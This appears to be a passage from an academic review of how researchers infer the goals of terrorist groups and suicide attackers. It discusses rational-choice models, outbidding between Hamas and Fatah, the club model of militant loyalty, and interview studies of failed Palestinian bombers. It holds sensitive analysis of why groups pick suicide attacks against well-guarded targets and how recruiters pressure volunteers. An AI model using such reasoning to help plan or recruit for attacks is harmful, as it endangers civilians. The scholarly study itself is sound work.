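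In an invented example, the supporters want a policy of 3, the organisation wants 10 and the expected concession is 3. Each player loses 1 per period for every point between the policy and its ideal. Each values a period at 90 per cent of the one before, so a gain of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 10 in total. In one round of attacks, the government loses 3 and the supporters lose 1 in money and 2 in suffering, and the organisation has a 1 per cent chance of coming to power as a result. The threat works if it passes three tests.

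- The government must prefer to concede. Withholding the concession for one period gains it about 3, but the attacks cost it 3 and the small risk of being overthrown costs another 0.7.
- The supporters must be willing to carry out the threat. They lose 3 in the period of the attacks, but restoring the concession is worth about 26.7 to them from then on. The risk that the organisation might win subtracts 0.4.
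- The organisation must be willing to fight. It values the restored concession too, because 3 is closer to 10 than 0 is, and it enjoys its supporters' money and respect. In this example it will fight as long as an attack costs it less than about 27.7.

The supporters in this example don't want the organisation to win, since its ideal is 7 points away from theirs and the government's is only 3 away. They back it anyway because the government fears it. Coe and colleagues show that an extreme organisation can even serve its supporters better than a moderate one, because it will fight for less money and frightens the government more. They compare this to nuclear brinkmanship, in which one side exploits the risk of a disaster that both want to avoid.

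In the basic model everyone knows everything, so the government always concedes just enough to prevent any attack. Coe and colleagues explain real attacks with another version, in which the players are uncertain about one another. Any test of the model against real violence is therefore a test of that version.

They test their predictions on Hamas and the Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Both groups' supporters wanted much less than the groups did. In an October 2003 poll, during a violent uprising, 76 per cent of Palestinians preferred two states or a single state that both peoples agreed on, and 21 per cent wanted Palestinian rule over both. Support for attacks on Israeli civilians averaged 29 per cent during the peace process of the 1990s, rose to 53 per cent in the uprising that followed, and fell to 41 per cent in 2005, when Israel withdrew from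 Gaza. Israeli deaths followed the same pattern, averaging 43 a year, then 190, then 51.

In Northern Ireland, the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 gave Catholics guarantees of equality, police reform and a local government, but left the region in the United Kingdom. Only 46 per cent of Catholics had called a British withdrawal essential, and almost all Catholics voted for the agreement. Republican groups killed about 60 people a year before the IRA's first ceasefire in 1994, and fewer than ten a year after 1998.

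The supporters' moderation is well documented, and it explains how a small concession can reduce violence without satisfying the group that commits it. The evidence that concessions caused the decline is weaker. The IRA's ceasefire came four years before the agreement, so the fall in violence may have helped make the concessions possible. The polls on support for the IRA were taken 20 years apart and used different questions, one about whether its members were "basically patriots and idealists" and the other about sympathy with its reasons for violence. For Hamas, the comparison covers only three periods, in which Israel's military tactics changed along with its policy.

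Coe and colleagues' most interesting evidence is about what supporters believed. In every poll from 2001 to 2006, about two thirds of Palestinians thought that armed confrontation had achieved rights that negotiation could not. In September 2005, 57 per cent named attacks as the most important reason for Israel's withdrawal from Gaza, and 15 per cent chose the official reason, which was to preserve a Jewish majority. Large majorities also expected Israel to return in force if rocket attacks continued, and most opposed further attacks from Gaza once the withdrawal was complete. These answers imply that the respondents did not value violence for its own sake.

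However, these beliefs might be false. Abrahms and Lula regard the same uprising as a political disaster for the Palestinians and a typical result of misreading what happened in Lebanon. If they are right, the Palestinian public made the same mistake as its leaders, and Coe and colleagues' polls show how widespread it was. The disagreement is about whether Israel would have left Gaza without the attacks, and neither the polls nor the success rates can show this.

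### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Clear proof that attacks have failed should stop a group that attacked because it wrongly believed they would work, but not one that wanted fellowship. Leaders' private forecasts from before their attacks would help even more in telling these groups apart, because a leader who predicted failure and attacked anyway could not have been counting on success.

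A concession that pleases a group's supporters but falls far short of the group's demands would test several explanations at once. In Coe and colleagues' model, the supporters stop providing money and recruits, so violence falls even if the group is still determined to fight. Leaders who overestimate how well violence works would see the concession as proof and try to attack more. Members who value the struggle for its companionship would also try to continue. The test would therefore separate the supporters' influence from the group's own wishes better than it would separate false belief from comradeship.

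Coe and colleagues acknowledge that some organisations live on drug trafficking or other crime and can fight without their supporters' help. If supporters' money and approval keep terrorism going, concessions to supporters should reduce violence much less in these groups than in those that depend on donations. Researchers could make this comparison without deciding in advance what the leaders want, although it is difficult to find out where a secret organisation gets its money.

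Testing Abrahms's explanation from weak leadership requires comparing leaders' orders with their groups' attacks. If local members attack civilians against instructions, the attacks are poor evidence of what the leaders want or think works. The rise in attacks on civilians after drone strikes fits this explanation, but it would also fit a group avenging its dead leaders. One could distinguish the two explanations by looking at groups whose leaders died of illness or were arrested quietly by police, because those losses also weaken control but give members less to avenge.

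## Rational-choice models of attackers and organisations, and their tests

A rational-choice model explains an act by describing goals and beliefs that would make it the best option available. Anyone can build such a model of suicide attacks, because every policy is optimal for some reward function, so the existence of a model is not evidence that it is true. To provide evidence for a group's goal, a model should predict behaviour that nobody used in building it, and models with rival goals should predict something different. For example, if Hamas wants popularity in one model and revenge in another, only behaviour on which their predictions differ can favour either.

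Most of these models treat the organisation and the attacker separately. For an attack to be rational, the organisation must gain something it values more than the member it loses. The attacker gives up the rest of their life, so their reward must come before the attack, come after death or go to somebody else.

### Five aims for the same attack

Kydd and Walter observe in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) that terrorists are too weak to impose their will by force and so have to persuade people. Words alone rarely work. If Al Qaeda had threatened on 10 September 2001 to kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, the threat would have had much less effect than the attacks did. Terrorists therefore use *costly signals*, actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. Kydd and Walter distinguish five strategies, which differ in whom the terrorists want to persuade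 and what they want that audience to believe.

| Strategy | Audience | What the group wants the audience to believe | Where it should work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The enemy | The group can go on inflicting heavy costs | The enemy has little at stake and cannot easily retaliate |
| Intimidation | The group's own population | The group can punish disobedience and the government cannot stop it | The state is weak |
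| Provocation | The group's own population | The government is evil, as its indiscriminate retaliation shows | The government is moderately brutal |
| Spoiling | The enemy | Moderates on the group's side cannot be trusted to keep a peace deal | Talks are under way and the moderates look strong |
| Outbidding | The group's own population | The group is more determined than its rivals | Several groups want the same supporters |

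Hamas's bombings of Israeli buses in early 1996 could fit four of these strategies. If the strategy was attrition, Hamas wanted to make the occupation too harmful for Israel to continue. If it was provocation, Hamas hoped for a harsh response that would radicalise moderate Palestinians. If it was outbidding, Hamas's real audience was Palestinians wavering between it and its secular rival, Fatah. Kydd and Walter describe Hamas's attacks before that year's Israeli election as spoiling. Fatah's leader, Yasser Arafat, had just won a Palestinian election, so Israelis thought he was strong enough to stop the bombers and concluded that he did not want to. Pape, however, recorded the campaign as retaliation for an assassination.

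Berman and Laitin (2008) write in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* that the bombings swung a close election to the right-wing Likud party. That was a success if Hamas wanted to wreck the peace process, but a failure if it wanted a quick withdrawal, because Likud was less willing to give up land. We therefore can't tell from the outcome which strategy Hamas was using.

The choice of target does not help much to distinguish attrition from spoiling either. Kydd and Walter expect groups that use attrition to prefer attacking dovish governments, which are more likely to make concessions, but spoilers also attack under dovish governments, because those are the ones that negotiate. The two strategies differ more clearly when talks begin to produce a withdrawal, because a group using attrition then has a reason to wait, as Hamas did in 1995, whereas a spoiler has a reason to attack. Since Hamas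 waited in one year and attacked in the next, either it changed its strategy or neither label describes it well.

Kydd and Walter also allow a group to follow several strategies at once, which makes their account harder to refute. They suggest that the attacks of September 2001 were probably both attrition and provocation. The United States then withdrew its troops from Saudi Arabia and invaded Iraq, which look like successes for attrition and provocation respectively. Only a restrained response that left the troops in place would have counted against both explanations. Bin Laden boasted in 2004 that the Bush administration had been easy to provoke, but he had also complained that the attacks brought more American troops to the Persian Gulf, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to provoke an invasion.

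Kydd and Walter dismiss some rival explanations without testing them. They mention analysts who think that many terrorist organisations have become businesses that exist mainly to enrich themselves and stay in power, and answer that all organisations seek power and wealth to further their political objectives. This is an assumption, and a similar one would rule out Abrahms's theory that terrorists want comradeship. The five strategies are a useful list of hypotheses, but Kydd and Walter illustrate them with examples instead of testing them against one another.

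### Competing for supporters

Outbidding departs further than any other strategy from the usual picture of terrorism as a contest with a government. Kydd and Walter point out that an outbidding attack may have no goal that concerns the enemy. Outbidding could therefore explain why groups continue attacks that win no concessions.

Mia Bloom's *Dying to Kill* (2005) makes the best-known case for explaining suicide attacks by competition between militant groups. As Crenshaw summarises the argument, organisations that use suicide attacks ultimately want to end an occupation or win independence, but the attacks also bring them prestige, recruits and money at the expense of rival groups. This fits the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, when secular and religious groups were competing to lead it. The Tamil Tigers are a poor fit because they faced the most competition between 1983 and 1987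 but had largely destroyed the other Tamil groups before their first suicide attack. Crenshaw also finds it hard to see which local rival Al Qaeda was trying to outdo.

If competition drives violence, countries with more armed groups should suffer more of it. According to Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025), in *Tug of War*, Findley and Young (2012) tested this prediction in *More Combatant Groups, More Terror?* and found no relationship. Other researchers have found positive or negative relationships. Conrad and Spaniel (2021), in *The Evidence*, examined every country from 1970 to 2015 and found support for the basic hypothesis. But even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because a weak state may have both many armed groups and a lot of violence because it cannot stop either.

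Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco argue that such correlations cannot refute outbidding. A group may attack more to keep up with a rival, but it may also attack less if the rival is so far ahead that competing seems hopeless. The rival can then attack less too without losing its lead. Across many conflicts the two effects might cancel out, leaving no correlation even if every group cared intensely about its popularity.

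They therefore built a model of one rivalry, between Hamas and Fatah, and fitted it to monthly records of attacks and opinion polls from 1994 to 2018. Each month, each group chooses whether to attack using the Boltzmann formula, taking future months into account. It gains utility from being popular relative to its rival and loses utility if it attacks. They estimate the loss from how often the group attacks overall, and the value it places on popularity from how much its rate of attack changes with its popularity.

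Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated that Hamas and Fatah both valued popularity, found attacks costly and gained support by attacking. Outbidding requires all three, but the researchers did not impose them on the estimates. A month with a Fatah attack shifted the gap between the shares of people who trusted each group by about one percentage point in Fatah's favour. A month with a Hamas attack shifted it by only 0.1 to 0.3 points in Hamas's favour. Yet the estimated chance of an attack in a given month averaged 42 per cent for Hamas and 11 per cent for Fatah.

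They then used the model to calculate what each group would have done if its rival had never attacked. Fatah was 34 per cent more violent than it would have been without Hamas's violence. During the peace process of the 1990s, when Fatah was far more popular, Hamas was about 4 per cent less violent than it would have been without Fatah's violence.

The outbidding model fitted the attacks better than two alternatives. In one, the groups did not compete for popularity, and in the other, each group gained something extra by attacking in the month after its rival attacked. These comparisons are a weak test of outbidding. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco did not compare it with a model in which the groups avenge Israeli actions or try to force Israel to withdraw, and their main model does not include Israel as an actor. They acknowledge that a cluster of Hamas attacks when the group was close to its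 least popular does not fit their model, and suspect that those attacks were meant to undermine peace efforts.

Hamas attacked often, although each attack gained it little support. The model explains this by a low cost of attacking and a strong desire for popularity. But the "cost" is whatever remains after the model accounts for popularity. If Hamas also enjoyed revenge, or its members enjoyed fighting together, those rewards would lower the estimated cost. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco accept that the low cost could reflect a different attitude to violence.

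The model also assumes that both groups are extremely patient and know how attacks affect public opinion. At the best-fitting discount factor, a group values popularity ten years from now 89 per cent as much as popularity today. The results hold for somewhat less patient groups, but an observer who badly misjudges a demonstrator's patience can infer the wrong goal.

Jacob Shapiro, in an article in Forest's *Special Double Issue on Terrorist Decision-Making* (2012), reports a finding by Jaeger and colleagues that secular Palestinian groups who carried out attacks gained support from other secular groups but not from Islamist ones, and that the same was true in reverse for Islamist groups. Hamas could still have gained on Fatah in relative terms by taking supporters from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller Islamist group, but it would not have been competing directly with Fatah for Fatah's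 supporters.

Outbidding makes one prediction that its rivals probably would not. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model, raising the cost of attacks for Hamas alone reduces violence, raising it for Fatah alone increases violence, and raising it for both leaves total violence unchanged. Two groups that wanted only to coerce Israel might make up for each other's missing attacks, but they would have little reason to attack more in total because one of them faced higher costs. So far these results come only from the fitted model. Outbidding has survived some tests it could have failed, but no one has yet checked this prediction against an observed change in costs, the test that would best distinguish outbidding from other goals.

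### Why members stay loyal

Berman and Laitin begin by asking why some religious groups are so good at violence. In October 1994 a few hundred Taliban, mostly seminary students, freed a convoy that warlords had stopped near Kandahar, Afghanistan, and took the city that evening. Within three months they controlled 12 of the country's 31 provinces. More experienced fighters had failed to keep the same roads safe.

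The club model comes from the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who studied strict Christian denominations. A *club* provides its members with services such as schooling, health care and help in hard times, and can exclude everyone else. In *Religious extremism*, Iannaccone and Berman use this model to challenge explanations of religious violence that emphasise militant theology. Many strict sects are peaceful, but the features that help a sect provide services may also help it run a militia.

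The main feature is loyalty. A convoy that has to pass ten checkpoints, each guarded by a different member of the group, gets its cargo through only if all ten resist the temptation to steal it. If each member is 90 per cent likely to be loyal, and they decide independently, the cargo arrives only 35 per cent of the time.

A guard who stays loyal gets an equal share of the profits, the satisfaction of doing his duty and continued access to the club's services. One who defects gets the whole cargo and whatever he can earn outside, but loses the services. He therefore stays loyal if

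B/N + r + C ≥ B + w,

where B is the value of the cargo, N the number of guards, r the value of doing his duty, C the value of the club's services and w his outside wage. (Berman and Laitin use a more general formula, but a simple sum shows how it works.)

In an invented example with ten guards, duty is worth 10, the services are worth 50, and a guard could earn 15 elsewhere. He stays loyal as long as the cargo is worth no more than 50. If the services were worth 95, the group could trust him with a cargo worth 100. But if the services were still worth 50 and he could earn 33 elsewhere, he would steal any cargo worth more than 30.

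The group therefore wants members with poor prospects outside it, but it cannot see who they are, so it demands a sacrifice to find out. A young man who spends years in a seminary, learning little that an employer would pay for, shows that he is not giving up much by joining. Berman and Laitin explain both the Taliban's long religious schooling and Hamas members' willingness to risk long prison sentences in this way. An attack by several people is like the convoy, since one member can ruin it by going to the authorities. The larger the attack, the more the authorities would pay for a betrayal.

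The theory predicts that religious groups that provide social services will be deadlier than similar groups that do not. Berman and Laitin found this in data from Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon. Hamas and Hezbollah, which run large service networks, were more lethal in their suicide attacks than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which does not, although all three have very similar ideas about holy war.

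This comparison is useful because it holds theology roughly constant, but it covers only three organisations, which differed in other ways that could matter. Iran spent more than $100 million a year on hospitals, schools and other institutions affiliated with Hezbollah between 1982 and 1987, and a group with such a sponsor may be deadly because it is rich. Providing services may also make a group popular, so that its neighbours are less likely to inform on it. The Tamil Tigers are a further difficulty, since they were secular but carried out more of the suicide attacks on Pape's list than any other group.

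Even if the club model is right, it gives little evidence about what a group is fighting for. Berman and Laitin think most such groups want local political power, but the inequality contains no term for the leaders' goal, and a group that wanted revenge would need loyal members just as much. The inequality doesn't settle what the members want either. It fits someone who stays for the company of other members as well as someone who stays for the clinic, and the comradeship Abrahms describes could be part of r or C.

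If a government opened a better clinic nearby, members would become easier to tempt away if they had stayed for medical care, but not if they had stayed for their friends. In the first case, the group would have to attempt less ambitious attacks. Berman and Laitin recommend improving government services because they expect this outcome, so their policy would also test their explanation of loyalty.

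### Matching the attack to the target

An organisation loses a committed member in a suicide attack, so Berman and Laitin ask why it would not always prefer attacks that the attacker can survive. They answer that a surviving attacker may be caught and give the other members away. Suppose success is worth 10 to the other members and capture leaves them with 0. If the chance of capture is p, an ordinary attack is worth 10(1 − p) to them. If a suicide attack always succeeds but losing the attacker reduces its value to them by 3, it is worth 7, so they will prefer it when the chance of capture is above 30 per cent. In an earlier paper, *Hard Targets*, Berman and Laitin accordingly predict suicide attacks where targets are well protected and the damage would be great.

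The same reasoning could explain why suicide attackers usually kill people of another religion. In Berman and Laitin's data this was true of 90 per cent of suicide attacks, whereas only 18 per cent of civil wars were between groups of different religions. Attackers who resemble their victims are harder for guards to identify and can often escape, so they do not need to die.

A religious explanation predicts much the same pattern, because a believer may expect no reward in heaven for killing fellow believers. The two explanations make different predictions about heavily guarded targets who share the attackers' religion. Al Qaeda used suicide attackers to kill the Afghan commander Ahmad Shah Massoud, a fellow Muslim. A Hindu suicide attacker from the Tamil Tigers killed Rajiv Gandhi, who was also a Hindu and was about to become India's prime minister again. The PKK's suicide attackers in Turkey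 shared a religion with their victims, but their targets were government buildings and the armed forces. Hamas used suicide attacks extensively against Israel, but it used ordinary attacks when it took Gaza from the weak forces of the Palestinian Authority in 2007.

Iraq is harder for the theory to explain. Berman and Laitin wrote in 2008 that suicide attackers there generally struck foreign troops or well-defended Iraqi targets, but Crenshaw had observed in 2007 that they mainly killed Shia civilians. Many of those victims were not well guarded and were hard to tell apart from the attackers. The evidence still favours the theory overall, since the much larger study *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* supports it.

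Organisations seem to choose their attackers with similar care. Shapiro reports that Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi found in 2007, using evidence from Israel, that terrorist organisations sent more skilled operatives against harder targets. Leaders would be expected to do this if they want their attacks to succeed and have few capable people. Researchers therefore cannot treat attackers as a random sample of volunteers. Unusual ability among those who attack important targets may reflect the leaders' selection more than any link between ability and the wish to die.

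These results are the clearest successes of the rational-choice approach. They count against the idea that organisations strike at random, or that the attackers' wish to die determines how a group fights. They support an assumption about the planner, but not any particular reward function, because leaders would have reason to save their best people for the most difficult attacks whether they wanted independence, revenge or fame.

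These successes also do not show that the leaders are right about what their attacks will achieve politically. An organisation learns within hours whether an attack reached its target, but it may never learn whether the attack made a withdrawal more likely. The leaders could therefore be excellent tacticians and still be wrong about the value of the whole campaign, as Abrahms and Lula argued.

### What an attacker could gain

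Berman and Laitin do not think that finding volunteers is the main obstacle to suicide attacks, since an organisation needs only a few. They describe three ways in which volunteering could be rational. The attacker may expect a reward after death, believe that the attack will help their family or community, or value being at one with a group enough to die for it.

Belief in an afterlife can make a suicide attack rational. Suppose that a man values the rest of his life at 100 and paradise at 20,000. If he thinks the attack gives him a 1 per cent chance of paradise, and that he has no chance otherwise, dying has an expected value of 200 to him, which is more than the 100 he gives up. But this reasoning predicts far more attackers than there have been. Berman and Laitin observe that belief in heavenly rewards is widespread, and that most American Christians believe in heaven and expect to enjoy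 it. Yet one estimate that Crenshaw cites puts the number of suicide attackers between 1983 and July 2005 at only 1,300. Belief in paradise cannot distinguish those few people from the millions who share it, nor can it explain the secular attackers in Lebanon and Sri Lanka.

Payments to families would give even an unbeliever a reason to volunteer. Crenshaw describes how Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq sent money to the families of Palestinians who died fighting Israel, and distinguished in its grants between suicide attackers and other "martyrs". But a payment is an incentive only if the attacker knows about it, cares about the family and would not have volunteered without it.

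Status is a less tangible reward. Crenshaw notes that becoming a martyr can offer someone with a disappointing life the prospect of joining an honoured elite. Attackers won't live to enjoy the fame, but they may enjoy anticipating it. Organisations sometimes hold elaborate rituals after a volunteer decides to attack, which make it harder to back out. This suggests that they expect some volunteers to change their minds as death approaches, much as Alice's preference changed when she reached the doughnut shop. A model that assigns each attacker one stable set of preferences would not account for such changes.

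The altruistic explanation requires another departure from full rationality, because the attacker must hold a false belief as well as an unselfish goal. One more bombing rarely makes much difference to a national cause, so the attacker has to exaggerate its importance. Berman and Laitin accept this and point out that decision-makers commonly overestimate their own influence, which may well be right.

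Together these accounts can fit almost any attacker. If he was devout, he wanted paradise. If he was not, he wanted to help his family, and if he had no family, he wanted glory. A critic can fairly object that a model explains nothing if researchers can keep adding rewards until it fits every case. Each reward becomes testable, however, if it implies that a particular change would discourage volunteers who want that reward and leave the others largely unaffected.

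| What the attacker wants | A change that should discourage them |
|---|---|
| Paradise | Religious leaders they trust teach that the attack forfeits it |
| Money for their family | The payments stop |
| Fame | The organisation keeps its attackers' names secret |
| To help a cause | They become convinced that attacks harm it |
| To be at one with a group | The group breaks up or rejects them |

These simple predictions are hard to test. A government that stops payments may arrest recruiters at the same time, and a religious leader who condemns attacks may lose the trust of the people he hopes to influence. Researchers would also have to count volunteers as well as attacks, because an organisation with a long waiting list could lose half its volunteers without carrying out fewer attacks.

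The best evidence so far that individuals respond to incentives comes from a 2012 study by Benmelech and colleagues, cited by Shapiro, which found that skilled recruits were more available when economic conditions were worse. A model in which attackers weigh what they are giving up predicts this, whatever reward they hope for, but so does the idea that hard times drive people to despair. The finding supports the view that circumstances affect who volunteers, but it does not show that the attackers were calculating or identify what they hoped to gain.

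## Interviews, recruitment forms and captured documents

Hamas's bombings in early 1996 may have been coercion, revenge or an attempt to wreck the peace process. We could ask the men who ordered them which it was, but, as Armstrong pointed out, their answers are evidence of their goals only if we assume something about when people tell the truth.

A statement is good evidence of a goal only if people without that goal would seldom make it. Suppose that 90 per cent of leaders who want a foreign army to leave say so in public, but so do 80 per cent of leaders who mainly want recruits. A public announcement then favours withdrawal over recruitment by only nine to eight. If 60 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second would say it in a private letter to a deputy, such a letter favours withdrawal by six to one. (All these numbers are invented.)

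People who do not know their own motives cannot reliably report them, even in private. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave the pair's position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

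Weiss and Weiss (2014) write in *Inferring cognition from action* that using a suicide attacker's final act to infer what the attacker valued is tempting but hazardous. They say that asking attackers would tell us more but is not feasible. That is true of attackers who succeeded, because they are dead, but some who failed are in prison.

### Would-be bombers and the men who sent them

*Making Palestinian “Martyrdom Operations”/“Suicide Attacks”* (Merari, Fighel and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews conducted between 2002 and 2005 with 15 Palestinians who had agreed to carry out a suicide attack and survived. The researchers also interviewed 14 organisers from Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and Fatah, who had prepared 52 attacks between them. Specialists in Palestinian affairs spoke to each man alone and in Arabic.

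The interviewers first asked the would-be bombers an open question about their motives, then went through a list of possible motives. Nine men rated the occupation as a very strong motive, seven said the same of paradise and five of personal revenge. They all named more than one motive, so a theory that allows each attacker only one goal does not match what they reported. The list may have prompted some of these answers, since it is easy to agree with a respectable reason that someone else suggests.

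For two of the recruits, behaviour alone would have revealed little about their goals. One, Majed (the names are fictional), was preparing to study abroad when a Hamas commander asked him to carry out an attack. He told the interviewers that he "did not know how to say no" and agreed, hoping to leave the country first. He went on a reconnaissance trip and recorded a farewell video, just as a willing bomber would have done, and police arrested him the day before he was due to set out.

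Salah at first refused because he did not want to die. His recruiter kept visiting him and offered his family $25,000. Salah said he decided alone in a mosque, while reading verses about martyrdom. The psychologists who tested him judged that he had a dependent personality, and Merari and colleagues think he agreed because he could not refuse men he saw as authorities. Money, faith and deference would each explain his consent. He may sincerely believe faith was the reason and still be wrong, as the shoppers were about why they chose their stockings.

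The organisers' answers are easier to check, because Merari and colleagues could compare them with the would-be bombers' accounts and with the indictments and verdicts in the organisers' own trials.

| Subject | What the organisers said | What the would-be bombers said | What the court files show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the first approach | Most said that every recruit volunteered | 7 of 15 said a recruiter approached them | Recruiters approached 46% of the 35 recruits whose recruitment is clear |
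| Hesitation | Rare or non-existent | 10 of 15 hesitated | 36% of 61 recruits abandoned the mission |
| Who wrote the farewell statement | Most said the recruit took part | All but one said the organisers wrote it | – |

On all three subjects, the organisers' version made them look less like manipulators of naive young men. They were franker about other things that reflected badly on them. Nine admitted they were unwilling to die in such an attack themselves, and 12 said they had told bombers to kill civilians at random. Merari and colleagues reasonably conclude that the organisers mostly told the truth except where it threatened their moral standing. The disagreement about recruitment may also be partly about what counts as volunteering, because a recruiter who approaches a youth known to have talked of martyrdom may honestly consider him a volunteer.

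The farewell statements matter for studying attackers' motives because they are often the only words an attacker leaves behind. If the organisers usually write them, the statements are evidence of the organisation's message. The organisers described the videos primarily as propaganda, meant to inspire Palestinians, frighten Israelis and impress the rest of the world.

Several of the researchers had served in the Israeli army or security services, and the prisoners may have adjusted their answers accordingly. The court files come from Israeli prosecutors, so they are not a neutral check on those answers.

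All the organisers interviewed said they would carry on even if their families suffered for it, and four had already had their homes demolished. They valued the cause highly, but most did not value it enough to accept certain death. One from Islamic Jihad said, "For me life is something basic."

Treating even the organisation as the agent was often a mistake, because local commanders decided on particular attacks. All five Hamas organisers and four of the five from Islamic Jihad said that they would have stopped if their political leaders had told them to, but three of the four from Fatah said they would not. The Hamas answers fit the group's 1995 ceasefire, which its leaders could impose. The Fatah answers fit poorly with Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model of outbidding, which treats Fatah as a single actor that decides each month whether to attack. The organisers also said that the timing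 of attacks depended on whether they had explosives, a recruit and a way through the roadblocks, although half of them said they also felt a need to respond to Israeli actions. A month without attacks may therefore show only that an attack was impossible.

### Second thoughts on the way

Many of the would-be bombers changed their minds as the attack came closer. Rafik had volunteered and threatened to go to another group if his superiors did not send him, but he became afraid on the way to the target and turned back. His partner Ali felt brave until he put on the belt. In another case, two men who had to wait out a curfew in a mosque had their first proper conversation there and agreed to give up.

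The simulated Alice, who sets out for the café and ends up in the doughnut shop, has the same pattern of choices, but we can't use her case to determine which of Rafik's two choices reflects what he wanted. He could have wanted to carry out the attack and lost his nerve, so that turning back was the error. He described it that way himself, as a failure to overcome Satan, but he was speaking as a member of a group that honours those who go through with it. He could equally have wanted to live, with excitement and loyalty hiding this from him until the last day.

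Chance also decided some cases. One man, Ramzi, turned back when he and his guide could not find a taxi, and Merari and colleagues think he might have gone through with the attack if they had found one at once. *New study delves inside suicide bombers* (2010) reports Merari's view that any impediment on the way makes a change of mind more likely, because those who hesitate need an excuse that saves their self-respect. If a missing taxi can decide whether a man dies, the outcome is weak evidence about whether he had a settled wish to die. This supports Elster's doubt that attackers always act on stable motives.

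A few volunteers instead attacked sooner than they needed to. One, whom an organiser had sent to attack inside Israel, entered a house at the edge of a small village and blew himself up, killing a 65-year-old woman and wounding her three grandchildren. Another was on his way to an Israeli city when he stopped in a border village and killed a shopkeeper who was alone in a grocery. Both had orders to kill as many people as possible and could have killed more by going further. Merari and colleagues infer that these men mainly wanted to die. This inference is sensible, but a frightened man who expected police to stop him might also have attacked early.

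### Whether attackers are suicidal

Most of the organisers said they would reject a suicidal recruit. Islam forbids suicide as an escape from personal problems, and the organisers called the attacks "martyrdom operations". Yet psychologists who examined the would-be bombers found suicidal tendencies in 40 per cent of them. Merari's team compared the would-be bombers with the organisers and with a control group of 12 men imprisoned for other political violence, and published the results in a companion article on personality.

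| Found by the psychologists | Would-be bombers (15) | Organisers (14) | Control group (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal tendencies | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Depressive tendencies | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Most of the would-be bombers also had a dependent and avoidant personality, which would make them easier for a leader or group to influence. Majed and Salah fit that description better than they fit the description of a man who wants to die.

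All six men with suicidal tendencies were among the 15 would-be bombers. If the six had been distributed at random among all 41 men, this would happen only about once in 900 trials, so chance is a poor explanation of the difference. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even if the 15 were a random sample of Palestinian suicide bombers, the true share with such tendencies could be from about 16 to 68 per cent. In most of the six cases the tendencies were too mild for a clinical diagnosis, although at least two of the men clearly expressed suicidal thoughts.

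Failed bombers may also differ from successful ones, and it is hard to know in which direction. Suppose 20 per cent of all recruits are suicidal. If 10 per cent of the suicidal recruits end up in prison, compared with 30 per cent of the others, because the others turn back more often, only 8 per cent of the prisoners will be suicidal. If suicidal recruits are instead clumsier, and so twice as likely as the others to end up in prison, 33 per cent of the prisoners will be suicidal.

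Relying on interviews with prisoners is a less serious problem than it looks, because the prisoners were not a small or peculiar group of attackers. Merari told the reporter that some of them had reached their targets and pressed the switch, and survived only because the bomb did not work. Failure was also common, since Crenshaw cites an Israeli security report that the authorities thwarted 74 per cent of planned attacks in 2004.

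The control group helps account for the depression that prison itself can cause, since its members were prisoners too. But the would-be bombers may have been depressed because they had failed at something that was supposed to make them heroes. The diagnoses also rest partly on inkblot tests and similar methods, whose validity many psychologists dispute.

In their 2012 article *Are Suicide Bombers Suicidal?*, the sociologists Robert Brym and Bader Araj criticised Merari's conclusions. They interviewed relatives and close friends of Palestinian bombers who had died, and found little sign that the bombers had been depressed or had wanted to die for personal reasons. This avoids the problem of studying only those who failed. But a family whose son died as a martyr enjoys respect that it might lose if neighbours thought he had killed himself out of despair, and a young man who hides his despair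 from the organisers may hide it from his mother as well. Brym and Araj's witnesses may therefore have underreported suicidality, while Merari's clinicians may have overestimated it.

Lankford goes much further than Merari and treats suicide attackers in general as suicidal. Lankford's book *The Myth of Martyrdom* draws on cases from Asia, Africa, Europe, the Middle East and North America. In 2014 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a summary of the book with comments by other scholars, many of whom were unconvinced.

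In *How many suicide terrorists are suicidal?*, McCauley (2014) first objects to Lankford's premise that all suicide terrorists are suicidal by definition, because they arrange their own deaths. This definition makes the claim true whatever the attackers' motives. It covers both people who are willing to die for a cause and people who want to die and need a cause, and the dispute is about how many attackers are of each kind.

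McCauley also doubts the book's comparison of 12 suicide terrorists in the United States with 18 rampage shooters and 16 school shooters, most of whom Lankford coded as having mental health problems. The numbers are small, and readers cannot check the coding because the book does not identify the shooters. Most of the shooters acted alone, whereas most suicide bombers belong to an organisation that arms them and chooses their target. Merari and colleagues point out that very few of the 2,937 suicide bombers between 1981 and 2008 acted entirely on their own.

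McCauley's main objection is that Lankford's cases are a small share of all suicide bombers. McCauley adds up figures for the Palestinian territories, Sri Lanka, Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan and gets a total of 3,478 suicide bombers. Lankford lists 142 attackers with risk factors for suicide but describes only about 40 of them in detail. McCauley suggests that if all 40 were suicidal, we might estimate that one per cent of suicide bombers are.

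That estimate is no better founded than Lankford's, because it counts every bomber whose life nobody has examined as not suicidal. If we grant that the 40 were suicidal and assume nothing about the rest, the true share of suicidal bombers could be anywhere from about 1 to 100 per cent. Ashworth and colleagues found the same kind of gap in Pape's data, which lacked the motives behind thousands of other attacks. McCauley has better grounds for saying that the 40 may not be representative, and that many people with risk factors for suicide are not ready to die.

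Sela and Shackelford (2014), in *The myth of the myth of martyrdom*, also find Lankford's claim poorly supported, and object that it neglects religious belief as a cause. Seven of the 15 would-be bombers called paradise a very strong motive, which gives this objection some support. But faith and despair may both contribute, because a man who wants to die and believes God forbids ordinary suicide has a special reason to find martyrdom attractive.

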